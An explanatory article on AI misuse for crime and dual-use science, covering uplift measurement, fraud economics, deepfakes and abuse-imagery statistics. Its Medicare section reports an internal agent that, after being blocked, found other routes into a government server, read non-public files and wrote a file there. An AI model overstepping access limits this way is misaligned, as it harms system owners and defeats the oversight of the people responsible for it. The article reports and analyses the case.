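# Misuse of AI for Crime and for Dual-Use Science

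## What misuse and dual use mean

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm or break the law. A fraudster who clones a young woman's voice and phones her parents for money is misusing AI. So is a hacker who has a chatbot write some of the code for a break-in, or someone who asks it for help with a biological weapon. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts "malicious use" into four groups: AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks.

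The evidence differs considerably between groups. There are many documented cases of scams, blackmail and sexual images made without the subject's consent, though Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Much of the concern about biological weapons comes from testing. Several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

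Much of the debate concerns a second idea, dual use. Knowledge or a tool is dual-use when people can use it both to help and to harm. A model that can explain how a virus spreads is useful to a public health office and possibly to a terrorist, and its developer cannot easily prevent the harmful use without losing the beneficial one.

### The systems

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means the same model can write cover letters, computer code and summaries of chemistry papers. The frontier moves quickly, so an ability that only one or two companies' models have this year may soon be common and cheap to use.

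Most people use a frontier model through its developer's servers, so the developer can monitor use, refuse requests and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters (the "weights", often many billions of numbers). Researchers and small companies value this independence, but the developer cannot monitor or block what people do with their copies, or take the copies back.

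An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line. For example, an agent can book a flight for its user instead of explaining how to book one, as a chatbot would. Because an agent acts, it can also take steps its user never asked for.

Biological design tools are more specialised AI models, trained on biological data such as protein or DNA sequences to predict or design molecules or sequences. The best-known predictor is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for working out a protein's shape, which earned two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. These tools are mostly useful to people who already know some biology.

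### Misuse, malfunction and misalignment

Misuse does not require the AI system to fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that human misuse may begin with a system that works exactly as intended. For example, a voice-cloning tool that gives a fraudster a convincing clone is working properly, but this is misuse because the fraudster's purpose is to deceive someone.

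In a malfunction, nobody wants the harm and the system gets something wrong, as when a medical chatbot states the wrong dose. In what researchers call misalignment, the system performs competently but acts against its users' wishes, for instance by reaching their goal through means they would have forbidden. Bengio and colleagues class both unreliable performance and loss of control as "malfunctions", separate from malicious use and from systemic risks such as effects on jobs.

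Distinguishing these cases matters because the remedies differ. A company can check who its customers are and decline criminal requests, but these measures don't help when an honest customer makes an innocent request and the system goes wrong by itself. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that, among catastrophic risks, autonomous misalignment and harmful human use may have different causes and call for different safeguards. They add that the categories can interact. For example, a criminal might hijack an agent that someone else is using honestly.

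### The Medicare portal

An Australian break-in shows how hard it can be to apply these definitions. On 18 June 2026, a research team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had an internal model look up public spending on medicines. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in *Press conference* (2026) that the model was repeatedly blocked and tried other ways to get the information. He said it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, where it opened non-public files and wrote files to the server.

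Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a more detailed timeline, drawn from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from a different body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agent ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings and had created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the model had seen patient records or personal information, deleted data or kept its access.

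*When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) reports that OpenAI, by its own account, did not discover the breach until 11 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI then took until 10 September to send an email, which went to an inbox for security tips from the public.

On the reported facts, this breach falls outside the definition of misuse and belongs under misalignment. A person who breached the server by hand could face a police investigation, but nobody has reported that anyone at OpenAI wanted a break-in. The staff asked for spending figures, which is lawful. In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to" during internal training and evaluation.

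If a user had told the same agent to get into the portal, and the agent had taken the same steps, that would have been misuse, even though the traces on the server might look identical. Misuse depends on what a person was trying to do, which the server's owner usually cannot see. This distinction affected the Australian government's response. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the government had designed and tested its incident procedures well for malicious cyber activity, but that the procedures did not suit a novel incident of this kind. Officials were unsure how new the event was, so they did not consider its wider implications early.

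Some cases fall between deliberate misuse and accident. A user may suspect that an agent will break rules to finish a job, and let it run anyway. The harm that follows is not quite deliberate, but it is not simply an accident either. Criminal law has long had words for this, such as recklessness and negligence. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the situation to owning a tiger and leaving its cage unlocked. The owner did not intend what the tiger did, but knew that it could happen. His comparison appeared in the Jamaica Gleaner's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), an Associated Press story about a run of such incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google.

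Some legal experts told the Associated Press that criminal investigations would face an extremely high burden, because the systems acted autonomously and no evidence showed that anyone had designed them to hack. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested to Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models intending to commit a crime, an approach that would not cover the Medicare case.

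Australia may go further. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a post on a blog that follows such incidents, reports that Albanese sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence, and that the review's 18 recommendations include options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Such offences already exist for bribery. A company can be guilty because it lacked adequate procedures to stop the conduct, even if its managers never wanted it. A company can therefore be held responsible for an event that isn't misuse. Stone similarly argues that OpenAI was responsible for telling the government what its software did once it knew, even though it did not intend it.

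### Dual use and information hazards

Two people might ask a chatbot the same question about why some people who have recovered from a certain virus catch it again. One designs vaccines and needs the answer to make a better one, and the other hopes to do harm. A correct answer would help both. They differ only in their intentions, which no one can tell from the question alone.

In arms control, "dual-use" has long described goods with both civil and military uses, such as certain machine tools and chemicals, and governments still license their export. The sense that matters here took hold in biology after 2001, when someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and senators. In 2004 the US National Research Council published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. Its committee, under the geneticist Gerald Fink, described the dilemma that techniques biologists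 use to fight disease could also help someone spread it. Because a ban would lose the benefits, the committee instead named seven kinds of experiment that experts should review in advance, and it relied heavily on scientists and journals to police themselves. It also called for a national advisory board, which the US government then set up.

Almost everything is dual-use in the literal sense, even a kitchen knife, so in 2007 the board narrowed the idea to "dual use research of concern". This is research whose results, as far as anyone can reasonably anticipate, others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or national security. The words "directly" and "reasonably" exclude research that could contribute to harm only through a long chain of further discoveries. In 2012 the US government turned the idea into a policy for the research it funds, limited at first to 15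 pathogens and toxins. A broader policy followed in 2024, and in May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

These rules are suited to a review committee that knows the scientist and the laboratory and has weeks to consider a written proposal. AI developers mostly lack that information and time. A chatbot receives a few lines from a stranger and answers in seconds, which is one reason some developers want to verify certain users before giving them more access.

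In 2011, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a related term, "information hazard," as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The definition excludes misinformation. Bostrom distinguished several forms, including hazards from specific data and from a general idea without details. Drawing attention to public facts can also be hazardous when few people have noticed which ones matter.

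Dual use and information hazard overlap but are not the same, since a laboratory machine can be dual-use without being information. Withholding hazardous information also hinders defenders, who need it too. Software security has a workable compromise in which the person who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Biology has no quick equivalent, because immunizing a population against a disease takes much longer than updating software.

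### Who the misusers are

Lone individuals usually have little money and, at most, one relevant skill. Their aims vary more than those of any organisation and include revenge on a former partner, sexual gratification, money and political causes. Some are experts. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Ivins died before any trial.

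Criminal groups want to make money and have money to invest in doing so. They hire specialists, buy stolen data and rent tools from one another, so a gang can use good software without having a skilled programmer. AI appeals to them, as it does to lawful businesses, because it cuts labour costs and works in many languages. They have little to gain from mass killing, which would bring police attention and no income.

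Terrorist groups may want exactly that. Their resources range from almost nothing to those of Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult that recruited science graduates in the 1990s. Despite its money, time and university training, the cult could not make its biological weapons work, and its attempts to attack with them killed nobody. It then turned to a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

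States have the most resources. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme while it was party to the treaty banning them. States also spy, spread propaganda and sometimes steal. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, and the aim of that theft looks more like a criminal group's than a state's.

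The same AI system may help a state laboratory work faster but might give an untrained person an ability they previously lacked. Researchers call the size of this gain "uplift". Few people have had both the skill and the desire to cause mass death. Much of the fear about biology is that an AI system could weaken this protection by supplying the skill to people who already have the desire.

### Two early forecasts

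These worries are older than chatbots. In February 2018, Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which looked about five years ahead. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and open to more people, create new kinds of attack, and make attacks more precise and harder to trace. Their examples included automated hacking, tailored phishing messages, weaponized drones and fake political videos.

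Two years later, researchers at University College London asked 31 people from universities, the police, government and industry to rank crimes that AI might enable over the following 15 years by harm, profit, feasibility and difficulty of prevention. Faked audio and video of real people ranked as the most worrying, alongside threats such as driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing and large-scale blackmail. Small burglar robots that enter through letterboxes ranked near the bottom, partly because a simple barrier would stop them.

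## How to measure what AI adds

Forecasts like these list crimes that AI might make easier. Measuring how much easier requires a comparison with what people can do without AI, because people committed fraud, broke into computers and tried to make weapons long before chatbots existed. If a novice grows a harmless bacterium with a chatbot's advice, the success alone shows little about what the chatbot added, because the novice might have managed with a textbook.

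### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is the difference between what a person achieves with an AI system and what that person would have achieved with the means they already had, such as web search, library books or an older chatbot. Those existing means are the baseline. Suppose 30 of 100 novices complete a task with web search, and 45 of 100 similar novices complete it with web search and a new model. The absolute uplift is 15 percentage points, and the relative uplift is a factor of 1.5. If only 5 of 100 would have succeeded with no help, someone who chose that baseline could call the same result a ninefold uplift.

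Capability is what the AI system can do by itself. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. That score is a good reason to suspect uplift, but it doesn't measure uplift. A novice may not know what to ask or may fail to spot a wrong answer, and an expert may already know the right one.

Researchers do not agree on what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects conflicting definitions. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, which would include a student writing a better essay. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, used the term for studies of how bad actors might carry out harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version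 to another, with no human in the comparison.

### Marginal risk

Uplift concerns a person and a task, while marginal risk is the risk a system adds to society as a whole, beyond what exists without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) brought the idea into this debate in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, where they asked what open-weight models added to the dangers of web search, closed models and other existing technology.

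Kapoor and colleagues proposed a framework with six steps. For tailored scam emails, the analyst names the threat and the people behind it, then asks how many such emails already arrive and what already stops them. Spam filters catch many, whether a human or a machine wrote them. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. The team checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They stressed that this did not make those studies wrong, only insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk.

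They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent, because people with little skill could use a model that someone else had tuned to depict a particular person. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new ones too.

The second judgement shows how quickly such findings age. In February 2024 they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating such searches with open models. Anthropic's threat report on abuse of its Claude models, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a group whose automated searches produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month. Claude is a closed model, so the case does not show whether attackers have succeeded with open ones, but it makes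 the old assumption about attackers' tools hard to defend.

A model can give a person great uplift and still add little marginal risk, for instance if an equally good model is already free. But a developer that compares each new model only with the previous one may find a small increase every time and miss a large total increase. Five releases that each raise the chance of success by 30% multiply it by 3.7. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

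### A project with five steps

Suppose a harmful project has five steps that must all succeed, and a person without AI has a 0.5 chance at each. The chance of finishing is 0.5⁵, or about 3.1%. If an AI system raises the chance of success to 0.9 on two of the steps, the chance of finishing becomes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 10.1%. The relative uplift is a factor of 3.24, and the absolute uplift is 7 percentage points.

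Now suppose that one of the unaided steps is much harder, with only a 0.01 chance of success, perhaps because it requires a material that few people can get. The AI system still multiplies the total chance of success by 3.24, but only from 0.06% to 0.2%. It is true both that AI more than triples the chance of success and that the project still fails about 998 times in 1,000. An AI system that helped only with the hard step, raising its chance from 0.01 to 0.1, would do more, because it would multiply the total by ten.

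Whether 0.2% is reassuring depends on how many people try. If ten people attempt the harder project, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from about 0.6% to 2%. If a thousand try, it rises from 46% to 87%. The expected number of successes matters most for a crime such as card fraud, but the chance of even one success may matter more for a weapon that could kill thousands.

AI may also change how many people try. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk as the frequency of attempts, times the probability that the whole sequence succeeds, times the resulting harm. If AI doubled the number of people attempting the five-step project and each tried three times as often, the expected number of successes would grow by a factor of about 19. The extra attempts would account for a factor of 6, and the AI system's help with the steps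 for a factor of 3.24.

A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. It distinguishes efficacy uplift (attacks succeed more often), volume uplift (attackers launch more of them) and target uplift (attackers can take on richer or better-defended victims). In seven of the nine scenarios, the study's risk models suggested that the AI systems of the time raised the expected damage, and no single factor explained most of the increase. These results rest on estimates from nine human experts for one scenario and from language models playing the part of experts for the rest. The human experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

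The five-step arithmetic also assumes the steps are independent, meaning success at one does not change the chance of success at another. In practice, a patient and skilful person tends to do better at all of them. Suppose half the people who try have a 0.9 chance at every step and the other half have 0.1. The average at each step is still 0.5, but the average chance of finishing is 29.5% instead of 3.1%, because the skilled half finish 59% of the time.

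If everyone has an AI system that raises the chance of success at the same two steps to 0.9, that average barely moves, to 29.6%. The skilled people gain nothing, while an unskilled person's chance of overall success grows 81-fold, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,200. A single uplift figure for the whole group would hide both facts.

Real projects differ from the simple chain in other ways too. People can retry a failed step, and a hidden mistake early on can ruin a later step that seemed to go well. Sienicki and Sienicki add that blocking one pathway may leave others open, and that evidence for one step does not necessarily support the whole pathway.

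### Speed, scale and depth

Investigators of real crimes rarely have probabilities for each step. In its threat report, Anthropic describes uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and looks for it in speed, scale and depth. As an example of speed, one intruder went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another campaign, one person targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14, an unusual scale for one person. Depth, which is harder to count, is how far an actor can get into an unfamiliar subject or system. For example, intruders who did not understand a victim's network left the details to the AI system.

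A large increase in scale may produce little harm. An operation that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Most of the content Anthropic identified drew little visible response from real readers. A crime is also not necessarily worse because AI did more of the work. Anthropic treats autonomy and harm as separate measures, and in several of its most serious cases a human directed every step.

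These judgements of uplift have no control group. Anthropic can see what a thief did with Claude but has to estimate what the thief would have done without it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for a model. Researchers can run the same benchmark on every new model, which makes benchmarks good for tracking capability, but they cannot measure uplift because no human takes part. Benchmarks can also misstate capability. Bengio and colleagues note that a model may score too high because it saw the answers in training, or too low because it got stuck where a human could easily have helped it continue. Results also depend on the choice of test. In 2025, one AI system placed in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one.

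A controlled trial comes closest to measuring uplift. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, usually giving both groups internet access, and compare the results. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce probably comes from the AI system. The finding applies to the people, task and model version tested.

It is hard to keep a control group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, notes that search engines increasingly have AI built in, so a control group allowed only the internet may use it anyway. Participants can also consult a chatbot at home. Payment matters too, because people who have little reason to finish a task may not show what a determined criminal could do. For biological weapons, laws and treaties prevent researchers from testing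 the actual task, so they use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and have to argue that the results also apply to weapons.

Trials also tend to be small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists trials from 2023 to 2026, including ones with eight, ten, 57 and 100 participants. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) If three of five people succeed with AI and one of five succeeds without it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time.

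Trials need more people when successes are rare. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need roughly 200 people in each group to detect the rise from 3.1% to 10.1% in the five-step project. To detect the rise from 0.06% to 0.2% in the harder version, it would need more than 10,000 in each. This is one reason to test single steps, even though the result for one step is weak evidence about the whole project.

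Researchers disagree about what to do with small trials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes that it makes no sense for uplift studies to pursue statistical power (the ability to detect a real effect). It favours describing in detail how AI changes people's behaviour, and argues that nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer from such a study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, by contrast, asks for a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times as strict as the customary 0.05. Detailed description can reveal why a novice failed, which a success rate cannot. But companies rely partly on such tests to decide whether to release models and which safeguards to add, so the claim that nobody needs a clear answer is hard to accept.

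Trials and benchmarks show what could happen, but researchers need records from outside the laboratory to learn what criminals actually do. Surveys of police forces can show what officers encounter and whether it is changing. They miss a crime if the victim never reports it or if nobody recognises that AI played a part. For example, a father who sent money after hearing a cloned voice may believe that he heard a human impersonator. Surveys of the general population can reach people who never went to the police. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in 10 countries about sexual images made of them without their consent. Such surveys still depend on victims knowing what happened and being willing to tell a stranger.

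Incident databases collect individual cases, often from news stories. They are useful for showing that a type of crime exists and how it works. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one in which monthly reports of incidents involving AI-generated content have risen significantly since 2021. That rise may reflect more crime, more interest from journalists, or both, and the database alone is not enough to tell how much each contributed.

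Threat reports from AI companies offer details that few outsiders could get, because the companies can read what the criminals typed. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic objects to rivals covertly distilling Claude partly because Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copy, but it also has a commercial interest in stopping them.

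Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, and it says they are not typical. Readers therefore cannot use them to estimate what share of fraudsters use AI, or whether spies misuse Claude more often than thieves do. The company came closer to a count when it searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

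The cases also include only misuse that Anthropic detected on its own models. Apart from one distillation case, none involved its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos. Better safeguards may explain that, but criminals may also have preferred cheaper models or used the strongest ones without being detected. One network of deceptive dating apps used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and short replies, so no single company's records would have shown the whole operation. Anthropic also can't track material from influence operations after it is published, so it relies on outside research to learn whether anyone read it.

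### Where the evidence is missing

Bengio and colleagues found little agreement among experts on how common AI-enabled extortion is, or how much AI-generated child sexual abuse material circulates in schools. Embarrassment and fear of further harm keep people and institutions from reporting incidents. Most of the evidence on AI manipulation comes from experiments, and researchers know much less about how well such manipulation works under realistic conditions.

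It is hard to establish whether AI is causing more cyberattacks. Good evidence shows that criminals and state-backed groups use AI, but a rise in recorded attacks could come from AI, better detection or something unrelated.

In biology and chemistry, researchers struggle to turn a measured capability into an estimate of risk. Studies are rare and expensive, chemical risks get less attention than biological ones, and developers sometimes withhold results because they are sensitive. Most evaluations test one AI tool at a time, although a real project might combine several. There are also almost no attacks to learn from. Murray and colleagues point out that this absence sets an upper limit on how large the risk has been in recent years, though not on what a more capable model might add. Experts still disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled people more efficient or gives novices abilities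 they lacked.

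## Fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse imagery

Fraud depends more on persuasion than on technical skill, so AI changes it mainly by reducing the work each deception takes. A romance fraudster who types every message can keep up only so many conversations, and clumsy grammar may expose the scam. A language model can carry on thousands at once in fluent Portuguese or Polish. Other AI tools make the deception more realistic with a copied voice or a photograph of someone who doesn't exist. AI has also made sexual images easier to fake. Making a fake nude picture of a classmate used to take editing skill and patience, which probably kept most people from trying.

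In *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), Europol, the European Union's police agency, describes fraud as the fastest-growing area of organised crime. Criminals use AI to write scripts for call-centre staff, to pose as bank helpdesks or police officers, and to make emails in a chief executive's name more convincing. Some fraud centres use voice bots to make the first calls and pass only the promising victims to a human. Europol draws mostly on qualitative intelligence from major investigations, so the report gives little idea of how common these methods are.

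### The cost of a contact

Fraud is profitable when the share of people contacted who hand over money is greater than the cost per contact divided by the average loss per victim. Suppose each contact costs the fraudster $2 and a victim loses $500 on average. The break-even rate is then 2/500, or 0.4%, so a fraudster who contacts 100,000 people needs more than 400 victims to make a profit. If AI cuts the cost per contact to 2 cents, the break-even rate falls to 0.004%, and the fraudster needs more than four.

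This exaggerates the change for the crudest scams, because mass emails cost almost nothing long before chatbots. The conversations with people who replied took much more effort. In 2012 Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, used this difference to explain why so many scam emails were absurd. An implausible story about a Nigerian fortune puts off everyone except the most credulous, so the fraudster doesn't waste hours on people who will never pay.

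Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 people reply, and it costs $20 to pay a human worker to talk to each of them. The fraudster spends $2,000 on contacts and $20,000 on conversations, and needs 44 victims to break even. If an AI system holds each conversation for $1, the total cost is $3,000 and six victims are enough. The fraudster can then afford to talk to sceptical people too, and has less reason to tell an absurd story.

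In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues tested how well AI persuades people by sending 101 volunteers phishing emails, which try to lure the reader into clicking a link. About 12% of those sent a generic email clicked, compared with 54% of those sent one that an AI system had researched and written for them. Emails by human experts also achieved 54%, so the AI system's advantage over them was its lower cost. The researchers calculated that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. Microsoft's *New cyberthreats such as AI-enhanced phishing can boost the profitability of attacks* (2025) gives the same upper limit. But clicking a link is only an early step towards losing money, and AI does not remove a fraudster's other costs, such as phone numbers, bank accounts and money laundering.

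### The dating apps

The clearest published example of using AI conversation to deceive people at scale is a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a studio in China, which advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas on the apps, which had talked with at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. The apps targeted users in the United States.

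That is about 169,000 messages a day. The studio would have needed about 350 people working every day to send that many, if each could send 480 in an eight-hour shift. Users received at most 94 messages each on average over the two weeks. At an assumed price of half a cent per message, the messages would have cost the studio about $11,800, or 47 cents a user, so even small payments could have made the business profitable.

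Users swiped through a feed of profiles, roughly three-quarters of them AI personas and the rest real people, with no way to tell them apart. Matching and messaging used up an allowance, which users refilled with coins they bought in the app. The software also generated fake likes and profile visitors.

The real people were gig workers, whom the studio recruited by invitation and paid per message, video call or social media follow. They did what Claude could not, such as appear live on camera, which helped convince users that the app was genuine. When they wrote messages, a smaller model from another company suggested three replies, and the worker tapped one.

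No single exchange looked like fraud, and a reviewer who read a hundred of them might have found nothing to object to. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, which is lawful when customers know they are talking to software. A flirtatious message from a made-up character is harmless in such an app. The studio deceived customers through what it told them and profited from the coins, but neither was visible in the conversations.

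In a small number of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, and Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted other companies, but did not report how much money the users had spent, so the size of the operation is much better documented than the damage.

### What the police figures measure

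For its *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), the international police organisation INTERPOL used a questionnaire, answered by 36 of 49 countries, that covered how often AI featured in cybercrime cases. The possible answers ran from "never" to "frequently", or "not sure". "Occasionally" was the answer from 47% of respondents, and "frequently" from 8%. INTERPOL (2026) added the two figures and announced on 3 August 2026 that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa". The survey supports a much weaker claim, that 55% of the responding countries saw AI in cybercrime cases at least occasionally.

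Those percentages match 17 and three countries out of 36, so the 55% appears to be the share of countries whose officials had seen AI in cybercrime at least occasionally, not the share of crimes that involved it. Officials who had seen AI in one case in 50 could reasonably have answered "occasionally". They may also have missed cases, since only 22% of digital forensic units had a working knowledge of AI-driven threats.

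INTERPOL also reported that cybercrime losses in Africa had more than doubled, from $192 million to $484 million, mainly because of AI-assisted scams, stolen login details and automated deception. It took the figures from Microsoft, which credits the World Economic Forum's *Cybercrime Atlas Impact Report 2025* (2025), an account of work that supports police operations. These figures closely match the totals reported for two such operations. INTERPOL's *Major cybercrime operation nets 1,006 suspects* (2024) put the losses linked to the first, Operation Serengeti, at nearly $193 million worldwide, with more than 35,000 victims. CyberScoop's *Interpol-led crackdown disrupts cybercrime networks in Africa* gives a total of $485 million for the second, which took place in 2025.

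If so, the figures show what police uncovered in two crackdowns, and one large case could account for the whole increase. INTERPOL's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks, recover millions* (2025) attributes an estimated $300 million in losses and 65,000 of the nearly 88,000 victims to a single investment scheme in Zambia. Without that scheme, the second operation would have uncovered smaller losses and fewer victims than the first. INTERPOL's description of the scheme mentions advertising, cryptocurrency and apps, but not AI. Elsewhere in its African assessment, INTERPOL estimates the continent's direct losses in 2025 at $5 billion or more, about ten times the figure in its announcement.

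The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counts the complaints it receives, and its report for 2025 was the first with a section on AI. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that 22,364 complaints referred to AI, with losses of more than $893 million. These were 2.2% of the year's 1,008,597 complaints and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in losses.

The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million of the AI-related losses to investment scams, which are expensive with or without AI. IC3 (2026) received 72,984 complaints about investment scams of all kinds, with losses averaging about $118,000. The higher average for AI-related complaints therefore doesn't show that AI doubles what a fraudster can take. People aged 60 and over lost $7.7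 billion to online crime of all kinds, more than a third of the total.

The FBI warned that its AI figures may be too low. They could also be too high, because victims of fake "AI trading" schemes may mention AI simply because the advertisement did.

### Whether people can tell

Most people are poor at recognising fake voices. In a 2023 study by Kimberly Mai and colleagues at University College London, 529 listeners identified artificial speech 73% of the time, and training helped only slightly. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid tested newer voice clones in 2025. Their participants recognised a voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. When they heard a clone alongside the real speaker, they judged the two to be the same person about 80% of the time.

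Generated faces are no easier to detect. Sophie Nightingale and Farid found in 2022 that people told real faces from generated ones with 48% accuracy, slightly worse than chance. A separate group of participants, who received training and feedback, reached 59%. In 2024, Alexander Diel and colleagues combined results from 56 papers on deepfakes (realistic AI-generated or altered media) and found an average detection accuracy of 55.5%. The confidence interval ran from about 49% to 62%, so they could not rule out that people were guessing.

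Detecting a cloned voice is in some ways easier in these experiments than in real life. The participants knew that some of the recordings were fake and could listen calmly, unlike a father who hears what seems to be his daughter crying on a bad phone line. But he knows her voice far better than a volunteer knows a stranger's, and he can ask her a question or call her back. Calling a known number works however good the clone is, so it is better advice than listening for odd pauses.

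### Sexual images

A faked sexual image can do harm even when nobody believes it is real. Classmates may share it knowing it is fake, and the person shown is still humiliated. Detecting the fake does little for this victim, although detection might stop a fraud.

In the 10-country survey that Bengio and colleagues cite, about 2.2% of adult respondents said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a faked sexual image of them. In 2025 the child-safety organisation Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, and about one in 17 said they had been a victim. The tools have also become mainstream. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

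The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. In 2025 its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos, 14% more than the year before, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) reports that the number of videos rose by 26,385% to 3,443, which means there were only about 13 in 2024. The number of still images must therefore have fallen, from about 7,000 to about 4,600.

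The AI-generated videos are also more extreme. According to *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (Jacques, 2026), 65% of them fell into the most severe category in UK law, compared with 43% of videos made without AI.

Reports rose much more steeply than files. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives 491 reports containing such material in 2025, up from 193. One report can contain many images, so the 154% rise in reports is compatible with the 14% rise in files. According to a headline on IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*, the charity found more AI-generated abuse images in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025. All these counts depend partly on where analysts look and what the public sends them.

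Children also report images of themselves through a service that the IWF runs with the helpline Childline. In the first half of 2026, the service received 420 reports of images the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. According to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, some of these fakes may come from ordinary editing software.

Blackmailers who threaten to publish sexual images don't always need AI. INTERPOL's announcement mentioned 600,000 "sextortion detections" in Africa alongside a remark about deepfakes. According to its full assessment, most of these detections came from mass emails that threatened to release intimate content and demanded cryptocurrency. The figure therefore doesn't measure the number of victims, and the senders may not have had any images.

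Some AI-generated abuse material alters pictures of real children, who are clearly victims. Wholly synthetic material also does harm. Europol reports that it makes real victims harder to identify, because investigators have more images to analyse. They may search for a child who doesn't exist, or mistake a real child for a synthetic one.

### Countermeasures

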